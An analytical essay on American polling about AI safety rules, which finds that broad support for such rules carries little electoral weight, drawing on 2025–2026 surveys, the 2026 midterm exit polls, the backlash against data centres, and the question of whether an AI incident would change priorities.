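Most Americans say they would keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed AI down, but far fewer put AI among the issues that matter most to them. The difference matters because a politician who ignores a popular rule loses votes only if people care enough about it to change their vote.

### When rules slow AI down

In 2025, Gallup asked American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

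In the same survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, so they had some reason to see a slowdown as a loss. They may not have expected to lose the lead, though, since only 22% thought the country was falling behind.

The word "maintain" in Gallup's question probably raised support for the rules, because it implies that sensible rules already exist and that someone proposes to remove them. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and a person could want to keep existing privacy laws without wanting a new law on testing.

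Support was lower when the rules sounded tougher. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 survey in which 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". In the same survey, 20% preferred fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk from AI. The 62% is 18 points below Gallup's figure, but the two surveys differed in other ways, so the word "strict" may not explain the whole gap.

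The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers more alternatives. In June 2026 the institute, which advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between three policies for the most advanced AI, presented two at a time. The first was mandatory safety and security standards, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. The second was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The third was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

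| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Three times as many voters supported a ban when the only alternative was no regulation as when they could choose standards instead. A poll that offers only the two extremes could therefore make the public look eager to stop AI, when most people would accept much weaker rules.

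The wording of the institute's questions about standards versus no regulation slightly favored standards. The argument for standards mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, which are frightening, while the argument for leaving companies alone amounted to blaming users. An opponent of regulation would have preferred to mention new medicines or competition with China. But voters also favored rules over more moderate alternatives. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support was weaker among voters under 35, only 50% of whom chose required review.

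Support for oversight was not clearly lower when the question named an alternative. In five forced choices, between 62% and 78% of voters picked the option with more oversight. When the institute asked about three single proposals with no alternative, between 59% and 71% were in favour. This suggests that people were not just agreeing out of habit, although respondents came from opt-in online panels, where careless answers are a particular problem. The institute's most striking figure, the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, is weaker evidence because people were only asked whether they agreed with a statement.

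### What a cost named in a question leaves out

Labow found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly. These people may see slower development as a second benefit of safety rules rather than a sacrifice, so their answers to a question about slowing AI down can't show how much they would give up for safety.

The questions also don't specify how large the loss would be or who would bear it. "Slows innovation" could mean that a chatbot comes out two weeks late or a cancer drug two years late. Most people would probably think of the company's losses before their own. They would find it much harder to say yes to a $20 monthly charge, or to an extra year's wait for a treatment that a relative needs.

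Some trade-off questions state the disadvantages of only one option. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a poll by Blue Rose Research in which nearly 60% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving technology companies incentives to innovate. The wording included a warning that the incentives might let the companies profit while eliminating American jobs, but no mention of what helping workers would cost taxpayers. The result is good evidence that people sympathise with workers more than with technology companies, but little evidence of what they would give up to help those workers.

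These polls show that most people don't abandon AI rules as soon as they hear an objection. They don't show whether people would still support the rules if they had to pay for them, or whether they would hold it against a politician who voted against the rules.

### Problems that people name without help

Almost nobody in the United States names AI as the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults this question in July 2026 without offering a list of answers. Less than 0.5%, or about six people at most, gave an answer in the closest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology". That share had not risen above 1% in any month since January.

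By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the cost of living, and 1% the environment, pollution or climate change.

Gallup may have counted some answers about AI in other categories. Someone worried about automation might have said "jobs", and an unusual answer about AI might have gone under "other". But unemployment and jobs received only 1%, and all other non-economic problems together received 4%. Even if all those answers had been about AI, the total would be about 5%.

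A second open-ended question, asked closer to the election, also suggests that few voters put AI first. Pew Research Center asked voters what they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. According to the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, 29% named economic issues and 9% named ethics in government, the second most common answer, so no more than 9% can have named AI.

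Open questions are a harsh test, though, and people may still take AI into account once a candidate or a pollster brings it up.

### AI on a list of issues

Many more people call AI important when pollsters include it on a list of issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said in the autumn that AI was very important to their vote for Congress. It still ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%), the future of democracy (73%) and health care (68%).

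AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose poll, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. It had passed guns, abortion, climate change, child care and gas prices. An issue that starts near the bottom has a lot of room to climb, so the fast rise doesn't mean AI will soon compete with the cost of living, but it suggests that even a year-old ranking is out of date.

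Climate change offers a useful comparison because people have worried about it for much longer. On the same questions, it is about as low a priority for American voters as AI is:

| Measure | AI | Climate | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem (Gallup, July 2026) | Under 0.5%, for computers and technology | 1%, with the environment and pollution | 28%, the government |
| Very important to vote (Pew, 2026) | 44% | 41%, with the environment | 84%, the economy |
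| The same, among supporters of Democratic candidates | 54% | 66% | 88%, the economy |
| The same, among supporters of Republican candidates | 34% | 15% | 82%, the economy |

The totals don't show that the parties' voters differ much more on climate than on AI. Supporters of Democratic candidates were 51 points more likely than supporters of Republican candidates to call the environment and climate policy very important, compared with a gap of 20 points for AI. Climate change is a major issue for Democratic voters and a minor one for Republican voters, while AI is somewhere in the middle for both.

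Climate change has also stayed near the bottom of such lists for years. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup found it among the lowest-ranked issues, although roughly half of voters still considered it important. In October 2026, it came last of 11 issues, with 29% calling it extremely important to their vote (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). The economy, health care and the war in Iran topped the same survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). So time and more extreme weather have not been enough to make climate change a leading issue. AI could also remain a low priority, especially if its harms arrive gradually.

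### The exit polls of November 2026

In NBC News' exit poll for the 2026 midterms, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial one.

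Voters gave several other issues more weight than AI. The conservative site Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) quotes exit poll figures from nearly 80,000 voters. Government corruption was crucial or major for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74%, immigration enforcement for 73%, and AI and data centres for 56%. On average, voters gave one of these top two ratings to 3.8 of the five issues, so 56% is not very high.

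The bigger problem is that the question combined AI with data centres. Voters concerned about electricity bills, job losses or human extinction could all have given the same answer. News reports added to the confusion. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes NBC's figure as covering "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as covering data centres alone, and CBS News refers to "AI data centers".

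Voters who thought AI safety was crucial would presumably have said so when asked about AI and data centres, so the 23% is best read as an upper limit on their share, which could be far lower. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views of data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

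Still, voters' views on AI and data centres are partly linked. CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Some voters probably treated data centres as a stand-in for AI, as some did in the local ballots.

The exit polls also show that an opinion can have little effect on a vote. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won the Democrats some votes, or people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's position on data centres.

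*How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll said they were voting to express opposition to President Trump, and just under 2 in 10 to express support. Most voters named either the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, so fewer than half named anything else. These results make it hard to believe Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

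### Why wide support can carry little weight

One explanation is that people can only worry about so many things at once, so a new worry pushes out an old one. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. Gallup's monthly figures seem to fit this explanation. Between February and May 2026, the share of Americans who named an economic issue as the most important problem rose from 25% to 37%, while the share who named immigration fell from 20% to 8%.

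But those figures would look much the same even if worry had no limit. Most people give only one answer to Gallup's question, so when more people name one problem, fewer name the others. Someone who switched from immigration to inflation may have been just as worried about immigration as before. The exit polls, in which voters called almost four of five issues important, suggest that people can care about many things at once. But they don't have time to follow every issue or enough votes to act on each one separately. For AI rules, this limit on attention may matter more than any limit on worry.

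People also notice some problems every day. In the Blue Rose poll, nearly two thirds said their life had become less affordable over the past year. Drivers see the price of petrol each time they fill up, while someone who wants advanced AI tested before release may go for months without being reminded of it. Distance could matter in this way even if it hardly affects support. A person may favour a testing law just as much whether they expect a disaster in 2030 or 2060, but still think about the law less often than their rent.

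Daily experience can't be the whole explanation. Few Americans personally encounter federal corruption each week, yet nine in ten voters called it a crucial or major factor. Corruption and the state of democracy get constant news coverage, and each party blames the other for them. AI safety has caused less partisan conflict, so people are reminded of it less often and have less reason to connect it with their choice of candidate.

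The lack of party conflict matters for another reason. An issue can affect a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates, roughly as follows:

influence on the vote = importance of the issue × difference between the candidates

Suppose a voter gives the cost of living an importance of 9 and AI safety an importance of 6, and sees a difference of 1 between the candidates on the cost of living but none on AI. The cost of living then has an influence of 9 (9 × 1), and AI has none. If one candidate came out strongly against safety testing and the difference on AI grew to 2, AI's influence would rise to 12 (6 × 2), even though the voter cared about it no more than before.

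Voters currently see little difference between the parties on safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory testing before release, and the largest group in Labow's poll trusted neither party on AI. A candidate gains little by promising what the opponent could equally promise. Broad agreement therefore gives legislators less reason to take up a law, although it makes the law easier to pass if they do.

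Candidates for governor of Texas did take different sides on data centres. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them and repeatedly attacked Governor Greg Abbott, who had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Abbott announced a halt to new permits before the election, presumably to reduce the difference between them, but still lost. Many other issues were involved, so his defeat doesn't prove that data centres decided the race. But the fact that he changed his position suggests that politicians thought voters might punish them over the issue. The Pew survey gives them some reason to think so, since 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby and 8% liked them.

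Party conflict could make AI safety matter more in elections but erode its broad support. On climate change, for example, the parties' positions are easy to tell apart. Two thirds of Democratic voters call the environment and climate policy very important, but Republican voters rank them almost last among the issues.

### Whether a serious incident would create pressure

Some people who work on AI policy expect a serious incident to make AI rules a political priority. They believe that support for rules is already widespread, and that a disaster many people saw or suffered would make them demand action. They also think campaigners should prepare proposals that seem politically impossible now, because those proposals would have a chance after such a disaster.

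A shock can make an issue the public's top concern. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but less than 1% did by August 2026. Concern after smaller shocks can fade within months. The share who named war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July.

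An issue can still matter to voters after it drops from the top of their list. The war in Iran was still a crucial or major factor for 74% of voters in November. An incident could therefore give AI lasting weight in elections even if people soon stopped naming it first. However, the war continued to affect fuel prices, which reminded people of it daily, and there might be no such reminder of a single AI accident.

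In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht gives three reasons not to rely on an incident. The first is that one small enough to serve as a warning may never come. If safeguards stop most small-scale misuse, the first harm that gets through might come from a determined, well-funded group and be far too large to be a mere warning. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses could build up through slightly less hiring each year, with no month bad enough to shock anyone.

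The second reason is that people may not realise AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with AI could look like the work of skilled criminals. The origin of an engineered disease might take years to establish, as the long argument over the origin of COVID-19 suggests. Leicht argues that the best chance to pass laws comes at the moment of harm, so discovering AI's role two years later would be too late. By then, governments might have responded with better firewalls or faster vaccines, which would be worthwhile but would not change how companies develop AI.

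Leicht's third reason is that the incident may draw attention to the wrong risk. If a deepfake caused a stock market panic, legislators would probably write rules about deepfakes. If layoffs caused the alarm, they would turn to unions and employers rather than to experts on losing control of AI. The first incident may also matter most, because politicians who have taken a position and passed a law are less willing to change course after a second. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built because it took the German threat seriously. France designed them for the previous war, and the German army went around them.

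These arguments are speculative, and some are less convincing than others. Leicht accepts that shocks can build support for good policy if people prepare for them. The suggestion that there will be only one chance also seems too strong, since a much worse second incident could reopen a debate that the first had settled. A little evidence supports the point about near misses. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. In Gallup's series, the share who named computers or technology as the top problem was 1% that month and back below 0.5% in May. Only about 10 people in every 1,000 gave that answer at its highest, so even the small rise could be due to chance.

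No pollster appears to have measured how much priority people gave AI immediately before and after any of the incidents reported in 2026, so the incidents' effect is unknown. AI became more important to voters over the year, but electricity bills, hiring and the number of people using AI also changed, among other things, so the trend can't show how much any one incident contributed. Gallup's figures through July do rule out a large and lasting jump in the share of people who think of AI first.

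The backlash against data centres partly supports Leicht. It grew without a single shocking event, and it led to bans, moratoriums and other limits on data centres rather than to tests of AI models. Yet some opponents may accept other remedies. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on their AI systems, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. The guardrails included worker retraining as well as safety requirements, so it isn't clear which persuaded people. If the safety requirements did, campaigners could use voters' existing concern about data centres to win support for testing, without waiting for a disaster.
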